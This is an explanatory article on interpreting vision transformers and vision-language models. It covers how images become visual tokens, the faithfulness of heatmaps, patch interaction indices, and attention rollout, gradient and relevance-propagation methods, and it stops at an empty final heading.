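# Interpreting visual tokens and patch attention in vision transformers and vision-language models

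## What are visual tokens, and what does explaining a prediction by them mean?

A vision transformer is a neural network that processes an image as a sequence of small squares, much as a language model processes a sentence as a sequence of words. Each square is called a patch, and the vector of numbers that represents it inside the network is called a visual token. These networks classify photographs, match pictures with captions and process images for chatbots that answer questions about them. Because each token corresponds to a place in the image, researchers can display almost any measurement of the tokens as a heatmap over the picture, and many use these heatmaps to explain what a model did. Whether a heatmap can explain a prediction depends on what happens to a patch between the input and the prediction.

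### From pixels to a class

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) set out the standard design. The model cuts an image into square patches. For example, a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, gives a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches. (An image of height H and width W yields HW/P² patches of side P.) Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values. A linear projection multiplies these values by a learned matrix to produce a vector of 768 numbers in the Base version of the model and 1,024 in the Large one. This vector is the patch's first visual token.

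That vector doesn't indicate where the patch was in the image, so the model adds a learned position embedding to it. At the start of training, these embeddings carry no information about the image's two-dimensional layout. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that after training, patches that are close together have similar position embeddings, as do patches in the same row or column. The model also places one extra vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence. It corresponds to no patch and starts out the same for every image, and it brings the number of vectors the first layer receives to 197.

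In each layer, self-attention then moves information between tokens, and a small feed-forward network transforms each token separately. After the last layer (the twelfth, in the Base version), a classification head converts the final vector of the class token into a score for each class. The head does not use the final vectors of the 196 patches, so the patches affect the prediction only through the information that self-attention moved from them into the class token.

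### Self-attention and the residual stream

To carry out self-attention, the model multiplies each token by three learned matrices and so obtains a query, a key and a value. The attention weight that token i gives to token j depends on how well the query of i matches the key of j:

aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors. The division makes the weights of token i add up to 1. Token i then receives the weighted sum of the values:

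outputᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

If a patch of grass gives a weight of 0.6 to a patch of dog fur and 0.4 to itself, it receives 0.6 times the fur's value plus 0.4 times its own. Each layer runs several of these operations, called attention heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices. The Base model has twelve heads per layer. An attention map is the set of weights that one token gives in one head, laid out over the image.

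Visual tokens can exchange information however far apart they are in the image. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured how far across the image each attention head gathers information. They found that in the lowest layers some heads already span most of the image, while others stay local. The average distance grows with depth.

Each layer adds its output to a token's existing vector instead of overwriting it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running vector the residual stream and describe it as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. They studied small language models, but vision transformers have the same additive structure. So after layer 10, the token for a grass patch is the sum of the patch's original embedding and the outputs of ten layers, which include information from other parts of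 the image.

Elhage and colleagues also point out that each head adds its result independently, and that where a head takes information from is separable from what it moves. The attention weights determine the source, while the value matrix and an output matrix that maps the result back into the residual stream determine the content. An attention map shows only the weights, and a token with a weight of 0.6 contributes almost nothing if its value vector is close to zero.

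### Two kinds of image-text model

Models that combine images with text fall into two families, and a visual token has a different job in each.

The first is the contrastive image-text model, of which CLIP is the best-known example. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million images paired with text. One network encodes each image and another encodes each text as a single vector in a shared space. For a batch of N pairs, training raises the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) of the N true pairs and lowers it for the N² − N false ones. To classify a photograph, a user encodes a phrase for each candidate class and picks the phrase whose vector is closest to the image's. The model can score phrases this way but cannot write a sentence. Because the training objective applies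 only to the vector for the whole image, it does not directly train the token of a single patch to match the word for what that patch shows.

A vision-language model (VLM) here means a model that generates text and has an image encoder, a language model and a connector between them. In LLaVA-1.5 (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023, *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*), the encoder is CLIP's vision transformer, which takes images of 336 by 336 pixels. It divides each image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which gives a grid of 24 by 24, or 576 tokens. The connector, a two-layer network, converts each token into a vector of the same length as the language model's word vectors. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes how the model then places the 576 visual tokens before the tokens of the user's text,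 runs the whole sequence through the language model, and predicts the next word from the final vector at the last position.

In the language model, a causal mask sets each token's attention weight on all later positions to zero. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) observe in *Encoded but Unused* that visual tokens placed before the question therefore cannot take in any information from it. If someone asks LLaVA about the colour of a dog and then about the weather in the same photograph, the visual tokens are identical at every layer both times. The question can change only what the later text tokens draw from the visual tokens.

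Explaining a prediction by visual tokens is more complicated in newer models. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a connector that merges each 2 by 2 block of neighbouring encoder features into one visual token, so a heatmap over these tokens can be no finer than one block. The number of tokens varies with the size of the image. The model also uses a technique called DeepStack, which takes features from three levels of the encoder and adds them to the visual positions at the first three layers of the language model. Information about one region therefore enters the language model at four points, the input and each of these three layers.

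### Encoding, exchange and dependence

Explaining a prediction by its tokens can mean finding what a token encodes, which tokens exchange information, or which tokens the output depends on. Each of these requires a different measurement, and the results can disagree. Suppose a classifier correctly labels a photograph of a dog on a lawn, and one patch near the lower edge shows only grass.

The grass token encodes whatever someone could recover from its vector. One way to recover it is to apply the model's own output layer to the vector, a technique called the logit lens when used on language models. Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023) did this in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space* with the patch tokens of several classifiers, using images for which object outlines were available. In the last layer of a model with 32-pixel patches, the correct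 class ranked first for 71.91% of the patches on the object. It also ranked first for 56.24% of the patches that did not show the object, so at that average rate the grass patch would decode as "dog" more often than not.

Decoded labels need careful reading for this reason. *LATENTLENS* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) matches visual tokens to descriptions in words and uses a language model to judge the results. The judge has a separate category for labels that fit something elsewhere in the image, and these count as interpretable. "Dog" on a patch of grass would belong in this category if the dog were elsewhere in the image. The mismatch goes further in contrastive models. Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026) found in *The Explainability Illusion* that background patches usually score higher for the object's name than the object's own patches do.

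The grass token came to hold "dog" by exchanging information with other patches, which Vilas and colleagues tested by blocking connections. When they set attention between different patches to zero, the share of all patch tokens that decoded to the correct class fell from 60.73% to 0.12%. Blocking attention from the patches to the class token left the share unchanged. When they removed the object's patches from the input, the rate for the surrounding patches dropped from 56.24% to 38.68%, so some of the class information in the surroundings had evidently come from the object. The source of the rest is less clear. They suggest that the model's representation of a class may include the setting in which the class usually appears, as lawns often go with dogs.

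The route by which patches receive global information differs between models. *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* (Ma, Garg and Lucey, 2026) studied DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, and OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. It traced global information in certain background patches to those patches attending directly to the class token, the same connection that made no difference in the classifier. The two results are compatible because Ma and colleagues followed a subset of abnormal patches, while Vilas and colleagues averaged over all patches. Still, a finding about how tokens exchange information in one model does not carry over to the next.

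A patch's vector can decode as "dog" without the prediction depending on it. The classification head uses only the class token, so replacing the grass patch's final vector with random numbers would leave the prediction unchanged, even though that vector decodes as "dog". One layer earlier, the class token can still attend to the grass patch, so the patch's vector could affect the prediction. But the prediction might rely entirely on information from the fur, and only an intervention can settle whether it relies on the grass patch.

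What the intervention removes also matters. Painting over the grass in the photograph tests whether the model needed the grass, while replacing the grass token in layer 10 tests whether it needed what the token held by then, which may include information about the dog. Du, Nian and colleagues (2026) note in *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* that tokens under an object's bounding box can likewise carry information from outside the box.

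Du and colleagues also show that visual information can be present in a model without affecting its answers. They recoloured one object in a photograph and fed the altered version to only one of the places where the image enters the language model. In two sizes of Qwen3-VL, the change altered 65% to 74% of answers about the object's colour when made at the input, and none when made at the three later entries. In the original DeepStack model, however, the change altered 63% of answers at the later entries and 5% at the input.

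A VLM can also give a wrong answer when its visual tokens encode the right one, so encoding information doesn't mean the answer depends on it. Veikherman and colleagues studied errors about an object's colour, material or shape, using a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal vectors, to check whether the visual tokens contained the correct attribute. They estimate that the tokens contained it in 84.4% of the errors made by a LLaVA model with 7 billion parameters and 70.0% of those made by a Qwen2.5-VL model of the same size. Because a probe can pick up spurious cues, they also derived lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0%, which rest on an assumption about how the probe behaves when the evidence is made easier or harder to see.

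### Faithfulness and plausibility

A heatmap or a decoded label can be a plausible explanation without being a faithful one. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing an interpretation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. A faithful map over an image marks the regions that the output depended on. A map of what tokens encode, or of how they exchange information, may also be faithful in this sense, but showing that takes further evidence.

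Suppose the classifier recognises dogs largely by the lawns they stand on. A faithful map would highlight the grass, even though this would look like a mistake. If the map neatly covered the dog instead, it would look right but hide the classifier's reliance on grass from anyone who trusted the map.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people who could tell by looking whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They also object to scoring explanations against answers that people supply in advance. By that standard, a researcher who compares a heatmap with a hand-drawn outline of the dog is measuring plausibility. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random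 punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would quickly learn when to trust the model and would perform better, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how it reached its answers.

The usual alternative is to intervene with a deletion test, which removes the regions that a map ranks highest and measures how much the model's output changes. A large change is evidence for the map, but it may also occur because an image with holes in it is unlike anything in the model's training data.

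Any such test also relies on the heatmap's assumption that each part of the image contributes separately. Jacovi and Goldberg list this among the assumptions behind existing tests without endorsing it, and it fails easily. If the dog's head and body are each enough for the classifier, removing either one changes little, so neither would appear to matter in a test that deletes one region at a time. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to fail on some inputs, since an explanation simplifies the model it describes. They propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, so that a method may be faithful enough to use for one model, task or group of images but not for another.

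## Which patches exchange information?

Information from one patch can reach another patch's token only through attention. *From independent patches to coordinated attention* (Murphy, 2026) measured what this exchange contributes. A small vision transformer without attention blocks still assigned 69.2% of test photographs to the right one of 100 classes, compared with 78.2% for the complete model. Murphy then trained versions with a penalty on the information that attention writes into the tokens, which made it possible to map how much each patch receives. Exchanging about one nat (1.4 bits) for every ten patches raised accuracy by one to two percentage points. Without any exchange, the patches of a single image often favoured the equivalent of more than 50 classes.

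Such a map shows how much information arrives at a patch, but not which patches it came from. Researchers usually look for the sources in the attention weights. They also use "patch interaction" to mean that two patches jointly affect the model's output, which can happen without any attention between them.

### Rows and columns of the attention matrix

The weights in one attention head form a matrix with a row and a column for every token. Row i is the attention map of token i and shows where patch i takes information from. Column j holds the weights that token j receives and shows which patches take information from it. Each row adds up to 1, but a column's total can be close to zero if the other patches give patch j little weight, or far above 1 if they all give it a lot. The matrix is also not symmetric, so a grass patch may give a fur patch a weight of 0.6 while the fur patch gives the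 grass patch almost none.

A Base model with 196 patches has 38,416 patch-to-patch attention weights in each head. With twelve heads in each of twelve layers, it has about 5.5 million weights for one image, so any visualization must omit most of the detail. Some methods combine the attention matrices of successive layers to follow information through the network, while others score or select individual connections.

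### Scoring connections by how much they vary

In *Visualizing and Understanding Patch Interactions in Vision Transformer*, Ma, Bai and colleagues (2022) reduced the attention weights to one score for each ordered pair of patches. They had noticed that attention between an object patch and an unrelated background patch stays low in every layer, while attention between related patches varies a lot from layer to layer, so they used this variation to measure how important a connection is.

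For each head h, they first take the variance of the weight from patch i to patch j over the L layers:

Uₕ(i, j) = (1/L) Σₗ (aₗₕ(i, j) − āₕ(i, j))²

Here āₕ(i, j) is the mean weight over the layers. They then take the variance of these values over the H heads, because a plain average weakened the signal at the edges of the region:

U(i, j) = (1/H) Σₕ (Uₕ(i, j) − Ū(i, j))²

The score can miss a strong, steady connection because its first step measures how much a weight varies across layers. A weight that stays at 0.3 in every layer has a variance of zero, while one that alternates between 0.01 and 0.09 has a variance of 0.0016, even though the steady weight moves far more information if the value vectors are similar. The score also depends on how the heads are numbered, although the third head of one layer has no special relation to the third head of the next.

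In the resulting maps, most of a patch's high-scoring connections are to nearby patches. Some are to distant patches, usually in the background around the main object.

Ma and colleagues tested the scores by using them to restrict attention. They ranked all the scores for an image and kept the highest fraction. Each patch's window was the smallest rectangle containing that patch and the patches paired with it in the remaining scores. A patch with no remaining pairs could attend only to itself. They computed these windows with a trained model, then trained a new model in which each patch could attend only within its window.

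| Top-ranked connections kept | Connections inside the windows, per head | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| All (original model) | 38,416 | 81.20% |
| 50% | 38,334 | 81.62% |
| 20% | 10,283 | 81.25% |
| 10% | 8,866 | 81.90% |
| 5% | 6,801 | 80.60% |
| 2.5% | 4,971 | 78.28% |

The best setting used 23% of the connections and raised accuracy by 0.7 points. But the 50% setting removed only 82 of the 38,416 connections and still raised accuracy by 0.42 points. Much of the gain may therefore come from differences in training, since the 81.20% baseline is the figure published with the original ViT code. Ma and colleagues also didn't compare their windows with equally large ones chosen without the scores, such as squares centred on each patch. The experiment shows that a model can be trained to work without three quarters of its connections. It doesn't show whether the original model relied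 on those connections, because the new model could adapt to their absence during training.

Some patches had high scores with nearly every other patch, so their columns in the score matrix varied little. Ma and colleagues called these patches, which lay mostly in empty background, indiscriminative. Later work on attention sinks studies a similar pattern. Removing the 20% of patches with the least varied columns, while also using the 10% windows, raised accuracy from 81.90% to 82.40%. Removing half of the patches lowered it to 80.62%.

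A patch's "responsive field" is the part of its window that remains after this removal. Fields tended to be smaller for patches on the main object than for background patches, and they generally extended towards the object. Ma and colleagues then trained a model to predict these fields itself. On images of 224 by 224 pixels, accuracy rose from 81.20% to 83.11% with 16-pixel patches and from 74.46% to 78.74% with 32-pixel patches. On a bird species classification test, the gain was only 0.28 points.

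These models still have to compute every query-key match to decide which connections to exclude, so the lower counts do not translate directly into less computation. The published formula also multiplies the excluded scores by zero before the softmax, and since e⁰ = 1, an excluded patch still receives a positive weight. If the code follows the formula, information can still pass through connections that the map shows as closed.

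### Attention between keypoints

Another way to simplify the matrix is to sort patches into kinds and measure attention between the kinds. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2022) did this in *Demystify Self-Attention in Vision Transformers from a Semantic Perspective*, using an older image-processing algorithm called SIFT. SIFT marks keypoints, points that remain recognisable when an image is rotated, rescaled or relit. They treat the number of keypoints in a patch as a measure of how much meaningful detail it contains.

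For each patch and head, another patch counts as attended if its attention weight exceeds a chosen multiple of the average weight. The measure is the share of attended patches that contain keypoints, with each of those patches counted once per keypoint. For example, if a patch attends to six patches without keypoints and four with three keypoints each, the share is 12/18, or 0.67, whereas counting every patch once would give 0.4.

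In a 24-layer model, attention was broad in the first layers. It narrowed in the middle layers, where patches with keypoints received much more attention from one another than from patches without keypoints. In the last layers, a little attention returned to the rest of the image. Wu and colleagues interpret these stages as gathering global information, capturing key information and contrasting the object with its surroundings. Proximity could explain part of the pattern more simply, since keypoints cluster on objects and many heads attend to nearby patches.

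Wu and colleagues also hid patches from a trained model without retraining it. Hiding the 5% of patches that attended least to keypoints raised accuracy from 81.34% to 82.73%, and hiding 40% lowered it only to 81.06%. When they hid the patches that attended most to keypoints, accuracy collapsed at a threshold between 10% and 20% of patches. This shows that the ranking separates patches that are necessary for accuracy from patches that are not. It is weaker evidence about the connections between patches, because hiding a patch removes its content along with its attention.

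### Maps from the class token and from one patch

Current papers often show much simpler maps. In *Screening Is Effective for Visual Recognition*, Shimomura and Hotta (2026) average over the heads of the final layer and draw two rows of the matrix, one for the class token and one for the patch at the centre of the image. They use these maps to compare a standard vision transformer with their VisionScreen model, which replaces softmax attention.

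A patch's softmax weight depends on how well the other patches match the query. If two patches match equally well and no others match, each receives a weight of 0.5. If two more equally good matches appear, each receives 0.25. VisionScreen instead gives each pair of patches a relevance score that does not depend on the other patches. It sets the score to zero if the match falls below a threshold, and reduces it with distance in the image. Trained from scratch on ImageNet, VisionScreen reached 72.5% accuracy, compared with 68.1% for a standard model of similar size.

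The published maps all come from one photograph of a tench, a freshwater fish. The standard model's centre patch gives strong weights to what appears to be a fishing rod or reel, while VisionScreen's highest scores fall on the fish. The maps cannot support Shimomura and Hotta's suggestion that VisionScreen is therefore less prone to spurious correlations. The two models' maps plot different quantities, and VisionScreen's will tend to look more selective because its scores can be exactly zero. Both models also classify from the class token, so information the centre patch receives at the final layer cannot affect the prediction. The standard model may well rely on fishing tackle, but if it does so through the final layer, only the class token's map could show it, and an intervention would still be needed to test it.

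### Joint effects on the output

In its other sense, interaction means that two patches together change the output by more or less than the sum of their separate effects. Let f be the model's score for a class when only certain patches are visible. The interaction between patches a and b is

I(a, b) = f(ab) − f(a) − f(b) + f(none)

Suppose patch a shows a bicycle's wheel and patch b shows its handlebars. The score for "bicycle" is 0.2 when either patch is visible alone, 0.9 when both are, and 0 when neither is. The interaction is 0.9 − 0.2 − 0.2 + 0 = 0.5. The patches' separate effects account for 0.4 of the 0.9, and the other 0.5 appears only when both patches are visible.

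A negative interaction often means that the patches are interchangeable. If the score is 0.9 with either wheel or both, and 0 with neither, the interaction is 0.9 − 0.9 − 0.9 + 0 = −0.9. Deleting one region at a time would miss both wheels, as with the dog's head and body, but the interaction shows that the score depends on at least one of them being present.

These values depend on what else is visible. With the rest of the bicycle in view, the score might be close to 0.9 whatever happens to the two patches, and the interaction would be close to zero. Interaction indices therefore calculate the same difference in every context S, meaning every possible set of other visible patches, and average the results:

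Δ(S) = f(S with a and b) − f(S with a) − f(S with b) + f(S)

The Banzhaf interaction index gives every context the same weight. The Shapley interaction index gives the same total weight to every context size, from no other patches to all of them, and divides that weight equally among the contexts of that size. With n patches, a context of s patches has a Shapley weight of s!(n − s − 2)!/(n − 1)!.

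For instance, an image with four patches has four contexts for a and b: none, only the first, only the second, or both of the other two patches are visible. If Δ is 0.5, 0, 0 and 0.1 in these contexts, the Banzhaf index is 0.6/4 = 0.15. The Shapley index is (0.5 + 0 + 0.1)/3 = 0.2, because the two contexts with one visible patch share a third of the weight. The difference matters more in a real image with 196 patches. Nearly all sets of patches then contain about half of them, so the Banzhaf index mostly describes half-hidden images, while the Shapley index also gives substantial weight to images that are almost empty or almost complete.

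### The cost of averaging

An exact calculation needs the model's score for all 2ⁿ sets of n patches, or about 10⁵⁹ sets for 196 patches. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) evaluated every set only in problems with at most 25 elements, which have up to about 34 million sets. Larger problems require estimates.

The most direct method is to sample contexts at random. *MultiSHAP* (Wang and Wang, 2025) does this for pairs of one image patch and one word, with 49 patches per image. On a laptop, each example took 17.5 seconds with 32 sampled contexts and 70 seconds with 128.

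Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, fit a simple formula to the model instead. It predicts the score of a partly hidden image and caption by adding a constant, a value for each visible token and a value for each visible pair of tokens. An image with 196 patches and a caption with 30 text tokens have 25,425 pairs, so for larger models they first select the most promising tokens. Because CLIP encodes images and text separately, they can also encode 1,000 masked images and 1,000 masked captions, then score all one million combinations with little extra computation. This made the whole calculation about five times faster.

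Baniecki and colleagues let the user set the probability p that each token stays visible, to keep masked images closer to the training data. Setting p = 0.5 gives the ordinary Banzhaf weighting. Raising p to 0.7 made the explanations more accurate when less than half of the input was hidden, but less accurate when more than half was hidden.

Thies and colleagues replaced the simple formula with decision trees trained to predict the model's score from the list of visible tokens. They then calculated the trees' interactions exactly. On CLIP, this gave better explanations than the earlier regression for the same number of model calls. An optional correction for the trees' errors took about ten times as long and did not help.

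### What interactions reveal in image-text models

Pairwise interactions are especially useful for contrastive models, whose output measures how well two inputs match. A heatmap of single patches can show that a region mattered but not which word it matched. Baniecki and colleagues combined four pictures of different objects into one image, with a caption naming all four. They then measured how much of each explanation had the expected sign, which is positive between a word and its own object and negative between a word and the other objects. Shapley values for single tokens scored 0.37, little above the 0.25 expected by chance, while pairwise Shapley interactions scored 0.86.

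A gradient-based method scored even higher, at 0.92. *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions* (Moeller, Tilli and colleagues, 2024) derived it from the same four-term difference, with a black image and blank text as the "none" case. In photographs containing two kinds of object, the interaction between a word and the object it named was positive in 97.1% of cases. The interaction between a word and the other object was negative in 65.6%, which suggests that CLIP often lowers its score for a mismatch instead of ignoring it.

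Yet this method did poorly when Baniecki and colleagues used each explanation to choose which tokens to delete or insert. They attribute this to the method ignoring the effects of single tokens and of pairs within the image or within the caption. The method had beaten its rivals in tests by Moeller and colleagues that removed image patches and left the caption unchanged. So an explanation can be plausible, in that it matches the expected word-object pairs, without accurately accounting for the whole score.

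Interactions can also expose unexpected matches. For one caption mentioning a doll, Baniecki and colleagues found that the strongest interaction was between the word "doll" and a patch containing the printed word "dollar". Wang and Wang describe a model that was asked the colour of the top of a bottle in a refrigerator and answered "orange" instead of "white". They attribute the error to positive interactions between the question and colourful objects elsewhere in the refrigerator. This case is harder to interpret because their paper describes the measured score both as that of the predicted answer and as that of the correct answer, which are different scores when the model is wrong.

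*Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) provides evidence from a masking test that the indices find pairs that matter. On three datasets, hiding the pairs with the highest Shapley interactions reduced performance more than hiding the same number of random pairs, with both sets drawn from the most important tenth of features.

### Why attention and joint effects can disagree

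Two patches can attend strongly to each other without having a joint effect on the output. The value vector that the attention moves may be close to zero, or later layers may not use the information it carries. If the information reaches the class token, it may only add to the evidence already there. For example, if the wheel raises the bicycle score by 0.3 and the handlebars raise it by 0.2 in every context, their interaction is zero, however strongly their tokens attend to each other.

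Conversely, two patches can have a joint effect without attending to each other. The class token can take information from both, and the feed-forward network that follows can respond only when both pieces are present. In CLIP, a patch and a word cannot attend to each other because they pass through separate encoders. They interact only when the model compares the final image and text vectors.

A joint effect can even arise from the scale used to measure the output. Consider a model that processes each patch independently, so the patches exchange no information, and adds up their contributions to a two-class score. Suppose the score is −4 with both patches hidden, and revealing each patch adds 3. On this scale the interaction is 2 − (−1) − (−1) + (−4) = 0. The logistic function converts the four scores to probabilities of 0.88, 0.27, 0.27 and 0.02, which give an interaction of 0.36.

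## How is attention turned into a map of influence?

A map of influence has one number per patch, but a Base vision transformer produces 144 attention matrices for each image. Methods for turning these matrices into a single map differ in how they combine them and in what other information from the model they use.

### Raw attention and attention rollout

The simplest map, raw attention, shows the class token's attention weights on the patch tokens at one layer, usually the last. It needs no computation beyond the prediction. But by the last layer, the token at a patch's position also holds information from other patches, so a high weight on that token doesn't necessarily mean that the model used that patch. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review of explanation methods, warns that a raw attention map is not automatically an explanation.

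In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) found this problem in a small language model whose attention weights were almost uniform above the third layer. Their method, attention rollout, traces information back to the input. It treats each weight as the share of information that passes along a connection, multiplies the shares along each path from an input token to the class token, and adds the products. Multiplying the layers' attention matrices together performs this calculation for all paths.

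The calculation also has to allow for the residual stream, because each token keeps its existing vector when attention adds to it. Abnar and Zuidema write this step as V + AV = (A + I)V, where V holds the token vectors, A is the attention matrix averaged over heads, and I is the identity matrix, in which every token gives itself a weight of 1. They then halve the sum so that each row adds up to 1 again:

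Âₗ = 0.5 Aₗ + 0.5 I

Rollout = Â_L × … × Â₂ × Â₁

An example model has two layers, a class token and two patches. In layer 1, patch 1 attends mostly to patch 2, and each of the other two tokens attends only to itself. In layer 2, the class token attends mostly to patch 1. Each row lists the weights on the class token, patch 1 and patch 2, in that order.

| Row | Attention weights | After averaging with the identity |
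|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, class token | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Layer 1, patch 1 | 0, 0.2, 0.8 | 0, 0.6, 0.4 |
| Layer 1, patch 2 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Layer 2, class token | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.55, 0.4, 0.05 |

Raw attention at layer 2 is 8 times higher for patch 1 than for patch 2. In rollout, patch 1 reaches the class token by one path, with a share of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Patch 2 reaches it both through patch 1's token and directly, with a total share of 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.21. The remaining 0.55 comes from the class token's own starting vector. The two patches have almost equal shares because much of what the class token took from patch 1's position had come from patch 2.

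This result depends heavily on the equal split between attention and the residual stream. The model doesn't fix that split, since the vector that attention adds may be much longer or shorter than the one already in the residual stream. If attention were weighted at 55% instead of 50%, patch 2 would move slightly ahead, by 0.249 to 0.246. Without the identity matrix, patch 2 would lead by 0.74 to 0.16.

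Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats the weights as pipe capacities and calculates the maximum flow from each input token. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest connection. In the example, this gives 0.40 for patch 1 and 0.45 for patch 2, the reverse of rollout's ranking. Flow is also far slower. Abnar and Zuidema estimate that, for d layers and n tokens, rollout's running time is on the order of dn² and flow's is on the order of d²n⁴. With 12 layers and 197 tokens, that is about 500,000 steps for rollout and 200 billion for flow.

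Both methods use only attention weights. Rollout leaves out the value vectors and the feed-forward networks, as You, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*. A patch can thus score highly even if its value vector is close to zero. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore uses "influence" only for what the rollout matrix describes, not for what happened to the model's internal vectors. Abnar and Zuidema also warn that causal masks make rollout favour the earliest tokens. In LLaVA-1.5, these include the visual tokens.

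### Why one map cannot explain every class

Raw attention and rollout also give the same map for every class. The classification head calculates every class score from the same final class token, after all the attention has taken place, so the attention matrices don't depend on which class is being explained. For a photograph of a dog and a cat, any map made from these matrices alone is the same for "dog", "cat" or a class that isn't in the photograph.

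Say a patch of the dog's fur adds 3 to the dog score and takes 1 from the cat score, while a patch of the cat's ear adds 2 to the cat score and takes 1 from the dog score. An explanation should therefore count the ear as evidence for "cat" and against "dog", but a single number per patch cannot show both. Swapping the classification head's weights for the two classes would swap the model's dog and cat scores but leave the map unchanged.

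Such a map can still estimate which patches sent information to the class token. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses rollout to estimate each patch's contribution to that token, regardless of which class scores highest.

### Weighting attention by its gradient

To make a map specific to one class, a method needs information from that class's score. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, take it from the gradient, which measures how fast the score would change if one attention weight increased slightly. They multiply each weight by its gradient, set negative products to zero and average over the heads:

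Āₗ = mean over heads of (∇Aₗ ⊙ Aₗ)⁺

Here ∇Aₗ holds the gradients, ⊙ multiplies matching entries, and ⁺ replaces negative numbers with zero. Starting from R = I, each layer then updates the map:

R ← R + ĀₗR

The class token's row of the final R contains a score for each patch. As in rollout, the update adds up paths through the layers, with the identity matrix representing the residual stream.

The gradient depends on the value vectors and the later layers as well as the class. A token receives outputᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ, so the gradient for the weight aᵢⱼ is gᵢ · vⱼ, where gᵢ is the gradient of the class score with respect to that output. If the value vector is near zero, the product of the attention weight and its gradient is also near zero, however high the weight. The vector gᵢ depends on everything between this layer and the score, including the later feed-forward networks. Those networks affect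 the map only through this local gradient, because the update from one layer to the next still follows attention alone.

In layer 2 of the example, the class token gives patch 1 a weight of 0.8 and patch 2 a weight of 0.1. If the gradients for "dog" are 0.5 and −2, multiplying them by the weights gives 0.4 and −0.2, and the negative product is set to zero. If the gradients for "cat" are −0.5 and 3, the products are −0.4 and 0.3, and the negative one is again set to zero. At this layer, the dog map highlights patch 1 and the cat map highlights patch 2.

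Setting negative products to zero stops two negative connections on one path from wrongly multiplying into a positive one across layers. But it also removes the evidence against a class. If one head contributes 0.3 through a connection and another contributes −0.3, their average is zero. Setting the −0.3 to zero raises the average to 0.15, so the map shows support where the two heads cancelled each other out.

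A gradient also describes only the effect of small changes. If either of two regions is enough for the classifier, slightly reducing attention to one may barely change the classifier's output, so both regions would receive low influence scores.

The method takes one forward and one backward pass, plus another backward pass for each additional class. The model's code needs only small additions to record the attention weights and their gradients. Chefer and colleagues also extended the method to models in which image and text tokens attend to each other through separate modules. These models need four maps, which track influence within the image, within the text, and in each direction between them. The two maps between image and text start at zero because the image and text tokens have not yet exchanged information.

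*GMAR* (2025) also uses gradients to adjust rollout, but more coarsely. It weights whole attention heads in the average according to how much each one affects the prediction.

### Propagating relevance

A few months earlier, Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, had combined gradients with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP starts with the score of the chosen class and divides it among the numbers that produced it, layer by layer, back towards the input. These shares are called relevance. For a linear layer with inputs xⱼ and weights wⱼᵢ, the basic rule is

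Rⱼ = Σᵢ (xⱼwⱼᵢ / Σₖ xₖwₖᵢ) Rᵢ

If one input contributes 6 to an output of 10 and another contributes 4, an output relevance of 10 is divided into 6 for the first input and 4 for the second. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, which is called conservation.

Two operations in a transformer cause problems for this rule. Attention multiplies two matrices that both depend on the image, and applying the rule to each counts the relevance twice. The residual stream adds vectors that can nearly cancel. For example, if 100 and −99 are added to give 1, the rule splits a relevance of 1 into 100 and −99. The total is still 1, but such values can grow rapidly over many layers.

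Chefer and colleagues therefore rescale the relevance of the two inputs after each such operation. In the example, 100 and −99 become about 0.503 and 0.497. Rescaling keeps the values small, but it gives positive relevance to the branch that lowered the sum. In linear layers, their rule also passes relevance only through positive contributions.

To build the final map, the method multiplies the relevance of each attention weight by that weight's gradient, removes negative products, averages over heads, adds the identity matrix and multiplies the resulting matrices across layers, as rollout does. It does not use the relevance that reaches the pixels. The 2021 method mainly differs by using the attention weight itself instead of its relevance. This made it much easier to apply, because LRP requires a custom version of every layer.

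Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) object in *AttnLRP* that multiplying relevance by a gradient approximates a squared relevance. The resulting numbers are no longer shares of the class score, so a patch with twice the value of another did not necessarily contribute twice as much.

### Relevance through the whole network

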